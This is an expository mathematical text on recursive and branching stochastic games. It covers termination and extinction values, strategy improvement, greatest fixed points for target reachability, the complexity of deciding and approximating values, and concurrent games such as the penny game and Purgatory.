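To see this for a program, suppose that Min always moves to a successor where the least solution q* is smallest. Whatever Max does, a call with entry s returns with probability at most q*_s. After the return, the program finishes from r with probability at most q*_r. Max's later moves may depend on what happened during the call, but the second bound holds for every history, so the call returns and the program then finishes with probability at most q*_s q*_r. Induction on the number of steps then shows that Min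 can keep the probability of finishing to at most q*. Max can guarantee every value iterate, and these converge to q*, so q* is the value.

### Strategies that ignore the stack

By the same argument, Min has an optimal strategy with one fixed move for each of his positions. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that Max has one too, so neither player gains by randomising, remembering the past or looking at the stack of pending calls. In the example, Max should toss the coin whether f is running for the first time or a thousand calls are waiting for it.

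This is plausible because the program has to return from the current call before it can do anything else, and with a single exit the return carries no information. Each player may as well treat the current call as the whole game. However, this does not show that Max can attain the value. Her strategies might only approach it, and a move that looks best according to q* may keep the play in a loop.

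The proof for Max uses strategy improvement. Fix a strategy σ with one move for each of her positions, and let v be the vector of termination probabilities when Min replies as well as possible. As in a finite game, σ is optimal if v satisfies all the equations.

Otherwise there is a position u where σ moves to a successor with a lower v than some other successor w. Let σ′ be the strategy that moves from u to w and otherwise agrees with σ. We still have to show that this switch raises the value at u and lowers no other value.

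In a finite game, the proof followed the average of v as the token moved. For recursive games, Etessami and Yannakakis instead replace u with a random draw that returns from the current procedure with probability t and otherwise never returns. Let f_z(t) be the probability of terminating from z in this new game when Max plays σ elsewhere and Min replies optimally.

The cut removes the only position where σ and σ′ differ. Setting t to the value of u under σ therefore gives the old values of all positions, and setting it to the value of u under σ′ gives the new ones. Under σ′, positions u and w have the same value, so the new value of u is a solution of

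t = f_w(t).

Suppose first that Min also has a fixed strategy τ. Then the probability g(t) of terminating from w is a power series in t, where the coefficient of tᵏ is the probability of terminating after exactly k visits to u, if every such visit leads to a return. The coefficients are non-negative, so g is non-decreasing and convex. If g(t′) ≤ t′ for some t′ < 1, then g(t) ≤ t for every t between t′ and 1, because g is convex and g(1) ≤ 1. So if g(t) > t for some t, then g(t′) > t′ for every smaller t′.

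The function f_w is the minimum of these functions g over Min's fixed strategies, so it has the same property. Since f_w(v_u) = v_w > v_u, f_w is above the diagonal for all t up to v_u. It is still above the diagonal between v_u and v_w, because its value there is at least v_w. Every solution of t = f_w(t) is therefore at least v_w, and so is the new value of u. The other values cannot fall, since each f_z is non-decreasing. Max has finitely many such strategies, so repeating these switches must end at an optimal strategy.

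For the procedure f, cutting the game at Max's choice gives s = 1/4 + (1/2)s² + t/4, whose least solution is

s = 1 − √((1 − t)/2).

Suppose Max starts by looping forever. Then t = 0 and s is about 0.293, so tossing the coin looks worth (1 + s)/2, or about 0.646. As a function of t, the coin is worth 1 − (1/2)√((1 − t)/2), which equals t when t is 7/8 or 1. Switching to the coin raises the value of Max's choice from 0 to 7/8. This is more than 0.646 because the later calls of f also improve.

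The proof also gives an algorithm, but it is hard to run exactly. Each round evaluates σ by solving a min-PPS, whose values may be irrational, and then decides which of two successors has the higher value. The generalised Newton method approximates these values in polynomial time, but comparing them exactly can be as hard as PosSLP.

### Deciding whether extinction is certain

The values equal to 0 are again easy to find, because they are the ones still 0 after n rounds of value iteration.

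Deciding whether the value is 1 is in NP ∩ coNP, because a fixed strategy for one of the players serves as a certificate for either answer. If the value is 1, Max has a fixed strategy that makes extinction certain against every reply. Fixing that strategy leaves only Min's choices, and the polynomial-time test for a min-PPS confirms the answer. If the value is below 1, fixing a suitable strategy for Min leaves a max-PPS, which also has a polynomial-time test. In their 2005 conference paper, Etessami and Yannakakis placed the problem only in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because they did not yet have polynomial-time tests for the one-player systems.

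Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that this problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a finite game has value at least 1/2. Here is one way to carry out the reduction:

1. Turn the finite game into a stopping game. A small enough ε and a slightly lower threshold keep the answer the same, and an extra starting position brings the threshold back to 1/2.
2. Make every position a type whose single child is the next position.
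3. Let the target leave no children, and let each dead end leave two copies of the starting position.

Suppose that both players fix their moves and that the token then reaches the target of the finite game with probability p. The extinction probability x of the starting type is the least solution of

x = p + (1 − p)x²,

which is 1 if p ≥ 1/2 and p/(1 − p) otherwise. If the finite game has value at least 1/2, Max can repeat her optimal strategy in every copy and make extinction certain. If its value is lower, Min can repeat his and keep the extinction probability below 1. By the theorem on fixed strategies, nothing more elaborate can change either outcome.

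The game with s and u from the earlier sections is an example that doesn't need the first step. Its value is 1/2, and after the change extinction has value 1. If the coin instead leads to the target with probability 0.49, extinction has value 0.49/0.51, or about 0.961.

Branching makes it possible to turn the question of whether a game's value meets a threshold into the question of whether a value is exactly 1. For finite games, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide the second question.

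### Thresholds and approximations

Deciding whether the value is at least r is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP, even without players. The existential theory of the reals again gives a PSPACE upper bound, and a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of positions is fixed.

Meiburg's results improve the general bound. The value is at least r if Max has a fixed strategy such that every fixed reply by Min leaves an extinction probability of at least r. A PosSLP subroutine can check each reply. The two-player problem needs one more layer of guessing than the one-player problem, so the threshold problem is in the third level of the counting hierarchy. Using the existential theory of the reals places it only in the fourth level.

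Approximation avoids PosSLP. Etessami and colleagues observed that their solver for one player gives a way to check an approximation for two. Guess a fixed strategy σ for Max and a fixed strategy τ for Min. Let q_σ be the values when Min replies optimally to σ, and q_τ the values when Max replies optimally to τ. Then

q_σ ≤ q* ≤ q_τ.

The left side comes from a min-PPS and the right side from a max-PPS, so the generalised Newton method can compute both to within ε/4. The verifier accepts the guess if the two results differ by at most ε/2 in every coordinate. The midpoint is then within ε/2 of q*, and each strategy is within ε of optimal. The verifier always accepts a pair of optimal strategies, because both sides then equal q*. Approximating the value is therefore a search problem in TFNP.

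The guess does not have to be exactly right. Take the system from the beginning, in which Max controls the Xs and Min the Ys:

X = max{0.7Y + 0.3, 0.6XY + 0.4}
Y = min{X, 0.8Y² + 0.2}.

Suppose we guess the second option for both players. Against Max's guessed strategy, Min does best by letting each Y split, which gives Y = 0.25 and X = 0.4/0.85 ≈ 0.471. Against Min's guessed strategy, Max does best with her first option, which gives X = 0.475. The value of X is therefore between 0.471 and 0.475, even though Max's guessed option is not optimal.

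Finding such a pair of strategies is the difficult part. Value iteration converges to the values without guessing a pair, but it can be very slow. Even without players, there are systems of length proportional to n on which it takes 2^(2ⁿ) rounds to get one correct bit.

### What a fast algorithm for finite games settles

Before November 2026, the reduction from finite games was evidence that deciding whether extinction has value 1 is hard. It no longer is, because finite games now have a polynomial-time algorithm. That algorithm does not show that the extinction problem is easy, because the reduction only translates finite games into extinction games. Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no reduction in the other direction.

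The new algorithm does solve linearly recursive games with one exit, in which a procedure makes no further calls after a call returns. As in the case without players, one first computes the values after each return, here by solving a finite game, and substitutes them into the products. With x_r known, each product x_s·x_r describes a chance position that moves to s with probability x_r and otherwise to a dead end, so the remaining equations also describe a finite game. Solving it gives the exact values in polynomial time. Etessami and Yannakakis had previously placed this problem in NP ∩ coNP.

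The equations of other recursive games still contain products of two unknowns, and the 2026 methods do not apply to these directly. The algorithms of Lu and colleagues and of Soleymani and Farina rely on nonexpansive maps, which never increase the largest coordinate difference between two vectors. Products can increase it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9) differ by 0.1 in each coordinate, but the products of their coordinates, 1 and 0.81, differ by 0.19.

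Linearising the products at a point y, as the generalised Newton method does, removes them. But the two coefficients that replace a product, yⱼ and yₖ, may add up to almost 2, so the resulting equations are not yet those of a finite game. The rescaling by Chatterjee and colleagues turns these equations into a game if the equations are halting for every combination of choices. A bad choice by Max can violate this condition, for example by leaving the equation x = x.

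A second obstacle is that the polynomial bound on the number of Newton steps holds only after all unknowns with value 1 have been removed. With two players, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding these unknowns.

Esparza, Gawlitza, Kiefer and Seidl had earlier designed two Newton-like methods for monotone polynomial systems with both max and min. Etessami and colleagues point out that the bound on the number of steps per additional bit of precision is exponential in the number of unknowns, and that there is no explicit bound on the number of steps before this rate begins.

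The *OpenAI Math Collection* has an entry on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, but none on branching or recursive games. It is still open whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for deciding if the extinction value is 1 or for approximating it.

### Several exits: no algorithm at all

The theorem on fixed strategies fails once a procedure has two exits, even with a single player. For example, the program in which Max raises a counter before stopping has value 1, but every strategy that ignores the stack succeeds with probability 0. With more exits, such programs can simulate probabilistic finite automata, which makes the programs' values uncomputable.

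A probabilistic finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability at least 1/2.

The program built from an automaton with one accepting state has a single procedure, with one exit per state and one box per letter. At the entry, the controller either picks a letter and calls the procedure again from that letter's box, or stops and returns at the exit for the initial state. When a call from the box for letter a returns at the exit for state p, the procedure draws the next state at random, using the automaton's transition probabilities for p and a, and returns at that state's exit.

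The stack stores the word, and the calls read it as they return, last letter first. The controller must choose the whole word before the first random draw, so she cannot react to the automaton's state. Her best probability of ending at the accepting exit is the supremum of the acceptance probabilities over all words. This construction does not work for procedures with one exit, because they cannot pass the automaton's state back to their callers.

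Etessami and Yannakakis used the connection with automata to prove undecidability results that hold even for linear recursion and a fixed bound on the number of exits. No algorithm can decide whether the value is 1 or whether it is at least a given number, both when the controller wants termination and when the controller wants to prevent it. When the controller wants termination, no algorithm can even distinguish a value of 1 from a value below ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Without players, all these questions are decidable. The values of controlled programs with one exit are always algebraic, but Etessami and Yannakakis think that with several exits they can almost certainly be transcendental.

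### Positive rewards: linear equations and rational values

The equations become simpler if the players care about a program's expected running time instead of its probability of termination. In *Recursive Stochastic Games with Positive Rewards*, Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis studied one-exit games in which every move has a strictly positive reward. Max tries to maximize the expected total reward, and Min tries to minimize it. If every move has reward 1, the total is the number of steps the program takes.

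Expected rewards add up, so a call with reward c has the equation

x_u = x_s + x_r + c,

where s is the entry of the called procedure and r the position after the return. The other equations take the average, maximum or minimum of the successors' values plus the rewards of the moves, and an exit has value 0. The least solution, in which some values may be infinite, again gives the values of the game.

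Adding x_r is correct even when the call might never return, because a call that runs forever with positive probability has infinite expected reward, which already makes x_s infinite. This argument needs every reward to be positive. If some moves have reward 0, a program can call a procedure that earns no reward and receive 1 after the return. The program's expected reward is then the probability that the procedure returns, which can be irrational.

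With positive rewards, every value is either infinite or a fraction with polynomially many digits. Both players again have optimal strategies that ignore the history and the stack. Strategy improvement works even if Max switches at many positions at once. Linear programming evaluates each of her strategies exactly, so the method needs no PosSLP comparisons. Wojtczak and Etessami added the method to their tool PReMo. Deciding whether the value is at least a given number is in NP ∩ coNP, while the same question about termination is at least as hard as PosSLP.

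Infinite values are a new difficulty, because the expected reward can be infinite even if the program terminates with probability 1. Suppose a procedure returns with probability p and otherwise calls itself twice, and each run of it costs 1 in addition to the cost of its calls. The expected cost satisfies

E = 1 + 2(1 − p)E,

so E = 1/(2p − 1) if p > 1/2. This is 5 for p = 0.6 and 50 for p = 0.51. At p = 1/2, the procedure still returns with probability 1, but the equation becomes E = 1 + E and the expected cost is infinite.

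Etessami and colleagues reduced the threshold problem for finite games to deciding whether such a value is infinite. This is possible because, in the construction with two copies of the start, the player who wants to reach the target minimises the reward, and she can keep it finite exactly when she can reach the target of the finite game with probability above 1/2.

The polynomial-time algorithm for finite games helps more here than with extinction. If the expected reward is finite for every pair of fixed strategies, the equations are halting, and the rescaling by Chatterjee and colleagues turns them into a finite game whose values the algorithm can compute. If some pairs of strategies give an infinite reward, the rescaling fails, and the best known bound for the threshold problem is still NP ∩ coNP.

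## Two players and a target type: why the greatest solution is needed

Suppose Max wants an individual of a particular type, the target type, to appear at some point in a branching process, and Min wants to prevent this. The equations again contain products, max and min, but the values are now the greatest solution instead of the least. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis proved this in *Greatest fixed points of probabilistic min/max polynomial equations* (2018) and gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for approximating the best probabilities when only one player makes choices. Before the first version of their paper appeared in 2015, nobody knew whether any algorithm could approximate these probabilities.

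One possible use is in medicine, where researchers use branching processes to model how tumours become resistant to several drugs through mutations. If the choice of drugs influences how the cells reproduce, a natural aim is to minimise the probability that a malignant type ever appears. When nobody knows how a type of cell reacts to the drugs, one can plan for the worst case by letting the opponent control that type.

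### Equations for avoiding the target

An individual has two children, of types a and b, whose lines of descent independently produce the target with probabilities r_a and r_b. The probability that at least one line produces it is r_a + r_b − r_a·r_b, which has a negative coefficient. The probability that neither line ever produces it is simply the product of their probabilities of avoiding it.

The unknown x for each type is therefore the probability that the target never appears among the descendants of one such individual. The polynomial for an action has one term for each rule that does not produce the target. Rules that produce it have no term, so the coefficients may add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the target appears in the next generation. A rule without children contributes a constant, because a line that has died out can no longer produce the target.

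Max wants avoidance to be unlikely, so the equations take the minimum at her types and the maximum at Min's. So a min-PPS describes a single player who wants the target to appear, and a max-PPS describes one who wants to avoid it.

Now take an individual that always splits in two and never produces the target. Its equation is

x = x²,

with solutions 0 and 1. The target never appears, so the right answer is 1, the greatest solution. The least solution, 0, is the probability that the line dies out. In general, iteration from 0 counts only families that die out without producing the target, while iteration from 1 gives the probability that the target has not appeared within k generations. The two limits can differ because a family may live forever without producing the target.

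For an individual that splits in two with probability 1/2, produces the target with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves no children, the equation is

x = (1/2)x² + 1/4.

Its solutions are 1 − 1/√2 and 1 + 1/√2, and only the first is a probability. The target is therefore avoided with probability 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293 and appears with probability 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Iteration from 1 gives 1, 0.75, 0.531, 0.391, 0.326, …, and iteration from 0 gives 0, 0.25, 0.281, 0.290, …. Both converge to 1 − 1/√2 because a line that does not die out keeps getting new chances to produce the target, and so produces it with probability 1.

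### Why the greatest solution is the value

Let g* be the greatest fixed point. Since individuals reproduce independently, the game in which Min tries to avoid the target for k generations has value Pᵏ(1). Max can choose k large enough that Pᵏ(1) is within ε of g* and then play her best strategy for k generations. Min therefore cannot avoid the target with probability above g* + ε.

Min can guarantee g* by always using, for each of his types, an action whose polynomial is largest at g*. Deleting his other actions gives equations x = P′(x) with P′(g*) = g*. Against any strategy of Max, the probability of avoiding the target for k generations is at least P′ᵏ(1), which is at least P′ᵏ(g*) = g*. So the value exists and equals g*, and Min has an optimal strategy with one fixed action per type.

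The same recipe can fail for Max. If she always uses an action whose polynomial is smallest at g*, then g* still solves the remaining equations, but their greatest solution may be larger.

### A value that no strategy attains

Etessami and colleagues give an example in which Max has no optimal strategy of any kind. She controls type B and can turn each B into an A or a C. An A leaves two Bs with probability 2/3 and otherwise no children. A C produces the target with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves no children. The equations are

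a = 1/3 + (2/3)b²
b = min{a, c}
c = 2/3,

and their only solution is a = b = 1/2, c = 2/3. Starting from a single B, the target therefore appears with value 1/2.

If Max tries to turn the first B into a C immediately, she succeeds with probability 1/3. She does better by first turning it into an A, which gives her two Bs with probability 2/3. If she then tries to turn both into Cs, she gets at least one C with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so her overall probability of success is 10/27, or about 0.370. Waiting for two, three or four rounds of breeding raises this to 0.402, 0.429 and 0.449.

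The limit is 1/2 because a line that only breeds dies out with probability 1/2, the smaller solution of x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², and otherwise grows without bound. Once there are k Bs, turning them all into Cs fails with probability only (2/3)ᵏ.

But Max cannot wait forever, because the target never appears if every B becomes an A. Whenever a strategy turns a B into a C with positive probability, one more round of breeding at that point would improve the strategy. So no strategy can attain 1/2, even if it randomises or depends on the whole history.

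### Probability 1 and probabilities close to 1

Reaching the target is called almost sure if Max has a single strategy that achieves it with probability 1. It is called limit-sure if for every ε > 0 she has a strategy that achieves it with probability at least 1 − ε, which means that the value is 1. Etessami and colleagues proved that every limit-sure turn-based branching game is also almost sure. If the value is 1, Max has a strategy that attains it, although she may have to treat individuals of the same type differently. This can fail for values below 1, as in the example above, where no strategy attains the value 1/2.

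Suppose Max can either split each A into two As or turn it into a B, and that a B produces the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves no children. The equations are a = min{a², b} and b = 1/2. Their only solution has a = 0, so the value of reaching the target from an A is 1.

No fixed rule for As attains this. If every A splits, the target never appears. If each A instead becomes a B with probability p, the avoidance probability solves x = (1 − p)x² + p/2, and is about 0.052 for p = 0.1 and 0.005 for p = 0.01. It is never 0 for a positive p, because the first A may become a B and fail.

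Max can make the target eventually appear with probability 1 by keeping one A in reserve. She lets the first A split. In each later generation she turns one of the two As into a B and lets the other split. Each new B has an independent 1/2 chance of producing the target.

### Deciding whether the value is 0 or 1

Polynomial-time algorithms decide both questions, even with two players. They use the same normal form as before.

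The value of reaching the target is 0 when the avoidance value is 1. The algorithm for finding these types first marks every unknown whose coefficients add up to less than 1, since its type can produce the target directly. It then marks an unknown with a linear or product equation once that equation contains a marked unknown, an unknown for one of Max's types once one of her options is marked, and an unknown for one of Min's types once both of his options are marked. The types left unmarked have value 0, because Min can always stay among them and so avoid the target with certainty. From any marked type, Max has a fixed strategy that gives her a positive chance of reaching the target.

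To find the types from which reaching the target has value 1, substitute 1 for the unmarked unknowns and sort the others into two sets, S and F:

1. Put every unknown with a positive constant term into S. Then keep adding linear equations and types of Min's that have at least one unknown in S, and products and types of Max's whose unknowns are both in S.
2. Among the remaining unknowns, put into F every product and every unknown whose coefficients add up to less than 1. Then keep adding linear equations and types of Max's that have at least one unknown in F, and types of Min's whose options are both in F.
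3. If some unknowns are in neither set, move them into S, extend S as in step 1, and build F again from scratch. Otherwise stop. The types in F are the ones from which Max can reach the target with probability 1.

In the example with the reserve, b goes into S because it has a constant term. The product a² goes into F, and so does a, because a² is one of Max's options. In the breeding example, a and c have constant terms and go into S, so b and b² go into S too, and the value is below 1.

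Step 3 matters when an individual can survive without branching. Suppose Max can leave a W unchanged or turn it into a B, so that w = min{w, b} with b = 1/2. At first w enters neither set, because one option leads into S and the other leads back to w. It then moves into S. This is correct because waiting never produces the target and a single B produces it with probability only 1/2.

For types in F, Etessami and colleagues construct a winning strategy that generalises the reserve. Max makes one individual in F the queen and all others workers. The queen's actions ensure that she either produces the target or has a child in F, who becomes the next queen. Let |P| be the length of the system in bits and n the number of unknowns. Whatever Min does, the probability is at least 2^(−|P|) that within n generations the target appears or a queen has two children whose lines can both lead to it. One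 of these children becomes a worker, and workers follow a fixed strategy that gives each of them a probability of at least 2^(−4|P|) of having the target among their descendants. If the queens never produced the target themselves, they would have infinitely many such workers, so the target appears with probability 1.

### Newton's method from below

Newton's method approaches a solution from below, so it seems suited to least fixed points only. Replacing x by r = 1 − x turns the greatest solution into a least one, but it also introduces negative coefficients. For example, x = (1/2)x² + 1/4 becomes

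r = 1/4 + r − (1/2)r².

The derivative of the right-hand side at r = 0 is 1, so the first Newton step divides by zero.

Etessami and colleagues keep the original equations and change only the preparation. They use the marking procedure to find the unknowns that equal 1 in the greatest solution and replace them with 1. They don't remove unknowns with value 0, although the algorithm for extinction does.

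If there are no players, or only Min makes choices, the remaining equations have exactly one solution in [0,1]ⁿ. Every remaining type can lead to the target whatever Min does. Under an optimal fixed strategy for Min, a population that survives forever therefore produces the target with probability 1, so the probability of avoiding the target is the probability of dying out first. The greatest solution is also the least, so the existing algorithms for extinction compute it.

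When Max makes the choices, several solutions may remain. For the type W, every pair with b = 1/2 and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/2 solves the equations, and the greatest solution has w = 1/2. Value iteration from 0 keeps w at 0, but the generalised Newton step maximises w + b subject to w ≤ w, w ≤ b and b ≤ 1/2, so it reaches w = b = 1/2 in one step.

This works because strategies that only wait do not lead the step to a wrong answer. Etessami and colleagues call a fixed strategy for Max linear degenerate if an individual can get stuck in a set of types, changing from one to another forever without dying, splitting or producing the target. Always leaving W unchanged is such a strategy. For any fixed strategy σ that is not linear degenerate, let q_σ be the least solution of its equations, which gives the probabilities of dying out without producing the target. They prove that g* ≤ q_σ for every such σ, with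 equality for at least one.

In the breeding example, the strategy that attains equality is to turn every B into an A. This strategy never produces the target, so it avoids the target with probability 1, but the population dies out with probability only 1/2, which equals g*. The least solution counts unlimited growth as a success for Max. This is correct because, once the population is large enough, she can switch strategies and succeed with probability close to 1.

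Each generalised Newton step equals an ordinary Newton step for one of these strategies. The earlier halving argument then applies with 1 − g* as the cone vector and gives essentially the same polynomial bound.

Max can use the same idea to come within ε of the value. The algorithm finds a fixed strategy σ for which q_σ is close to g*, and a second fixed strategy τ that gives every remaining type some chance of producing the target. She can follow σ until the population reaches 2^(4|P|+1)/ε individuals and then switch to τ. Or she can mix the two by following τ with a tiny fixed probability at each choice. If she turns each B in the breeding example into a C with probability 0.01 and otherwise into an A, the target appears with probability about 0.495, compared with 1/3 for the best fixed choice without randomisation.

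Deciding exact thresholds is still hard for greatest solutions, because the reduction from PosSLP for one-exit programs produces equations without cycles, which have only one solution. The upper bound for least solutions, the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, also applies, because g*_i ≥ r holds exactly when some x in [0,1]ⁿ satisfies x = P(x) and x_i ≥ r.

### Approximation with two players

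With two players, approximating the value is in TFNP, as it is for extinction. The certificate again consists of a fixed strategy for each player, here σ for Min and τ for Max, but τ must not be linear degenerate against any reply. Let g_σ be the avoidance probabilities when Max replies as well as possible to σ. Let q_τ be the highest probabilities with which Min can make the population die out without the target when Max plays τ. Then

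g_σ ≤ g* ≤ q_τ,

and some pair of strategies makes both sides equal to g*, so the verifier can compare the two sides as before.

The verifier must use the least solution for τ, because τ may never produce the target, for example by breeding forever. It must also check that τ is not linear degenerate, which takes linear time. Without this check, Max's strategy of always leaving W unchanged would give w = 0 as an upper bound, although the avoidance value is 1/2.

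### Why extinction is harder

Extinction can also be seen as reaching a target. If every individual that would have no children instead has one child of a new type called death, the original population dies out exactly when every line of descent reaches death. In this section's game, only one line has to reach the target.

This difference affects how hard it is to decide whether the value is 1. Whether the target is certain to appear depends only on which rules have positive probability, but whether extinction is certain also depends on the exact probabilities. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding whether a two-player extinction game has value 1.

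The reduction from finite games to extinction replaces each dead end with two copies of the starting position, and Max has to succeed in both. If one success were enough, the extra copies would only help her, and any positive chance of winning the finite game would make her certain to succeed.

A branching process and a one-exit recursive program have the same values for extinction, but not always for reaching a target, because a program must finish one call before it continues with the rest. Suppose Max can let an M have either two children, an M and an A, or none. Each A produces the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise has no children. In the branching process, Max can produce a new A in every generation, so the target appears with probability 1.

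In the corresponding program, M can either return at once or call itself and toss a coin after the call returns. If Max makes n nested calls before returning, n coins remain to be tossed, and she succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If she never returns, she never tosses a coin. The target is therefore limit-sure but not almost sure. Etessami and Martinov (2020), in *Qualitative Multi-Objective Reachability for Ordered Branching MDPs*, note that a polynomial-time algorithm decides almost-sure reachability for one-exit programs with one player, but that it was still open whether any algorithm could decide limit-sure reachability.

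### Several targets and simultaneous moves

Etessami and Martinov studied a controller who wants several target types to appear in the same family tree. Each choice may depend on an individual's ancestors and their positions among their siblings, but not on what happens elsewhere in the tree. In this setting, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability differ even in a branching process.

In their example, an M can either have two children, an M and an A, or become the second target. An A becomes the first target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves no children. The controller can produce n As before turning the last M into the second target, which reaches both targets with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. She cannot reach probability 1, because the choice at M cannot depend on whether an A has already become the first target. Etessami and Martinov conjecture that the difference disappears if choices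 may depend on the whole population.

The paper gives separate algorithms for the two questions. With k targets, both run in time 2^(O(k)) times a polynomial in the input length, which is polynomial when k is fixed. If k is part of the input, both questions are NP-hard. The paper leaves open how to compute or approximate the best trade-offs between the probabilities of reaching different targets. For finite processes with one player, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate these trade-offs.

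*Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which both players choose actions for the same individual at the same time. The greatest fixed point is still the value, and Min still has an optimal strategy that treats all individuals of a type alike, but he may have to randomise. In these games, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability differ even with a single target, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for each.

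Much less is possible for general properties of a family tree. Etessami and colleagues cite results by Przybyłko and Skrzypczak on turn-based branching games in which the winner depends on whether the tree belongs to a regular language, meaning one that a finite tree automaton recognises. Some of these games have no value, because the best winning probability one player can guarantee is lower than the best upper bound the other can enforce on it. No algorithm can decide in general whether the winning probability a given player can guarantee is at least 1/2.

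## Simultaneous moves: what changes when players do not take turns

Shapley's stochastic games are concurrent, meaning both players move at the same time. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player may have to choose at random to avoid being predictable. Each max or min in the equations becomes the value of a small matrix game. The values are still the least fixed point, but they can be irrational even in a finite game, and playing well can require probabilities too small to write out.

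### A matrix for every position

At a position u, list Max's moves as rows and Min's moves as columns. In each cell, write the unknown x_v of the position v to which that pair of moves leads. This gives a matrix A_u(x). Max picks a row at random, with probabilities of her choice, and Min picks a column in the same way. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest average that Max can guarantee equals the lowest average to which Min can hold her. This number is the value of the matrix, and the equation at u is

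x_u = Val(A_u(x)).

Linear programming computes Val. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) in which both players have to randomise, Val is (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c). Val is the largest entry if Min has only one move and the smallest if Max has only one move, so turn-based games are a special case.

Raising an entry of a matrix never lowers the value of the matrix game, so the equations are still monotone. Etessami and Yannakakis (2008), in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, proved that the least fixed point q* gives the values of finite games and of recursive programs with one exit per procedure. Min has an optimal memoryless strategy, which at each position u uses Min's optimal probabilities for the matrix A_u(q*). For every ε > 0, Max has a memoryless strategy that is within ε of the value, but she may have no optimal strategy.

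### A value of 1 that no strategy guarantees

Suppose Min hides a penny with heads or tails up, and Max guesses which. If Max is right, she wins. If she wrongly guesses heads, they play again, and if she wrongly guesses tails, she loses. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where the rows are Max's guesses (heads, then tails) and the columns are Min's choices (tails, then heads).

If Max guesses heads with probability p, she gets px + (1 − p) against tails and p against heads. The two are equal when p = 1/(2 − x), so the value of the matrix is 1/(2 − x). The equation x = 1/(2 − x) simplifies to (x − 1)² = 0, so the game has value 1. Value iteration gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with an error of 1/(k + 1) after k rounds.

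Max can win with probability at least 1 − ε by guessing tails with probability ε in every round. If Min always hides tails, Max eventually guesses right. If Min ever hides heads, the game ends, and Max loses with probability ε.

She cannot win with probability 1. If she never guesses tails, Min can hide tails forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which she guesses tails with positive probability after Min has hidden tails in every earlier round. Min can hide tails until then and heads in that round, which gives him a positive chance of winning.

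*Concurrent Reachability Games* (De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of position from which Max can win. From some, she has a deterministic strategy that always reaches the target. From others, she can reach it almost surely, but only by randomising. For example, if every wrong guess in the penny game led to another round, she could win with probability 1 by tossing a coin for each guess. From positions of the third kind, such as the start of the original penny game, reaching the target is limit-sure but not almost sure. Polynomial-time algorithms find all three kinds, so deciding whether the value of a finite game is 1 remains easy.

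### Irrational values in finite games

Suppose Max and Min each choose 1 or 2, and Max loses if the choices differ. If both choose 2, she wins. If both choose 1, a fair coin decides between winning and starting again. The matrix has rows ((1 + x)/2, 0) and (0, 1), so the formula gives

x = (1 + x)/(3 + x).

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and the value is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Max's best probability of choosing 1 is 2 − √2, which is also irrational.

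In a finite turn-based game, fixing both players' optimal moves leaves linear equations, whose solution is rational. In this game, the best probabilities depend on x, so x is multiplied by itself. Etessami and Yannakakis used games like this one to reduce SQRT-SUM to deciding whether the value of a finite concurrent game is at least r.

The reduction doesn't need chance positions, because the players can simulate a fair coin. Each picks heads or tails, and the next position depends only on whether the picks match. Either player can make a match 50% likely by picking at random, so neither can gain an advantage.

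### Probabilities too small to write out

In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (2009), Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen stacked copies of the penny game. Dante must climb the seven terraces of Purgatory, and each day he plays the penny game against Lucifer. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he returns to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever. The value of reaching Paradise is 1 from every terrace.

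Suppose there are only two terraces and Dante accepts a risk of ε. On the second terrace, he can guess tails with probability at most about ε, because Lucifer may be hiding heads. If Lucifer hides tails there, Dante falls back to the first terrace about 1/ε times before he guesses right. Each time he climbs again, he risks wrongly guessing tails on the first terrace, so to keep the total risk near ε, he can guess tails there with probability only about ε².

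With a third terrace, he has to climb the lower two about 1/ε times, so each climb may fail with probability only about ε². By the same reasoning, he can guess tails on the first terrace with probability about ε⁴. Each additional terrace squares the probability of guessing tails on the first, so with n terraces it is ε to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen proved that Dante cannot do much better. To have a 3/4 chance of reaching Paradise from the bottom of seven terraces, a memoryless strategy must guess tails on the first terrace with a positive probability of at most 12⁻³², about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. With 50 terraces, the limit written in binary starts with more than 10¹⁵ zeros. Remembering Lucifer's earlier moves doesn't help much. Any strategy with a 3/4 chance of success on seven terraces lets Lucifer keep Dante in Purgatory for an expected 2 × 10²⁵ years or more. If Dante tosses a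 fair coin every day, he has a 1/128 chance of getting out within a week.

Min can need such small probabilities too. However, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen showed in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) that Min has short near-optimal strategies if the positions have only a fixed number of different values. The same is not true of Max, who needs very small probabilities in Purgatory even though its positions have only the values 0 and 1.

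Value iteration and strategy iteration are slow on these games as well. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen proved in *The Complexity of Solving Reachability Games Using Value and Strategy Iteration* that both can take a doubly exponential number of rounds to find any useful approximation. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012) showed in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* that another method finds exact solutions in polynomial time if the number of positions is fixed.

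### From PSPACE to guessed strategies

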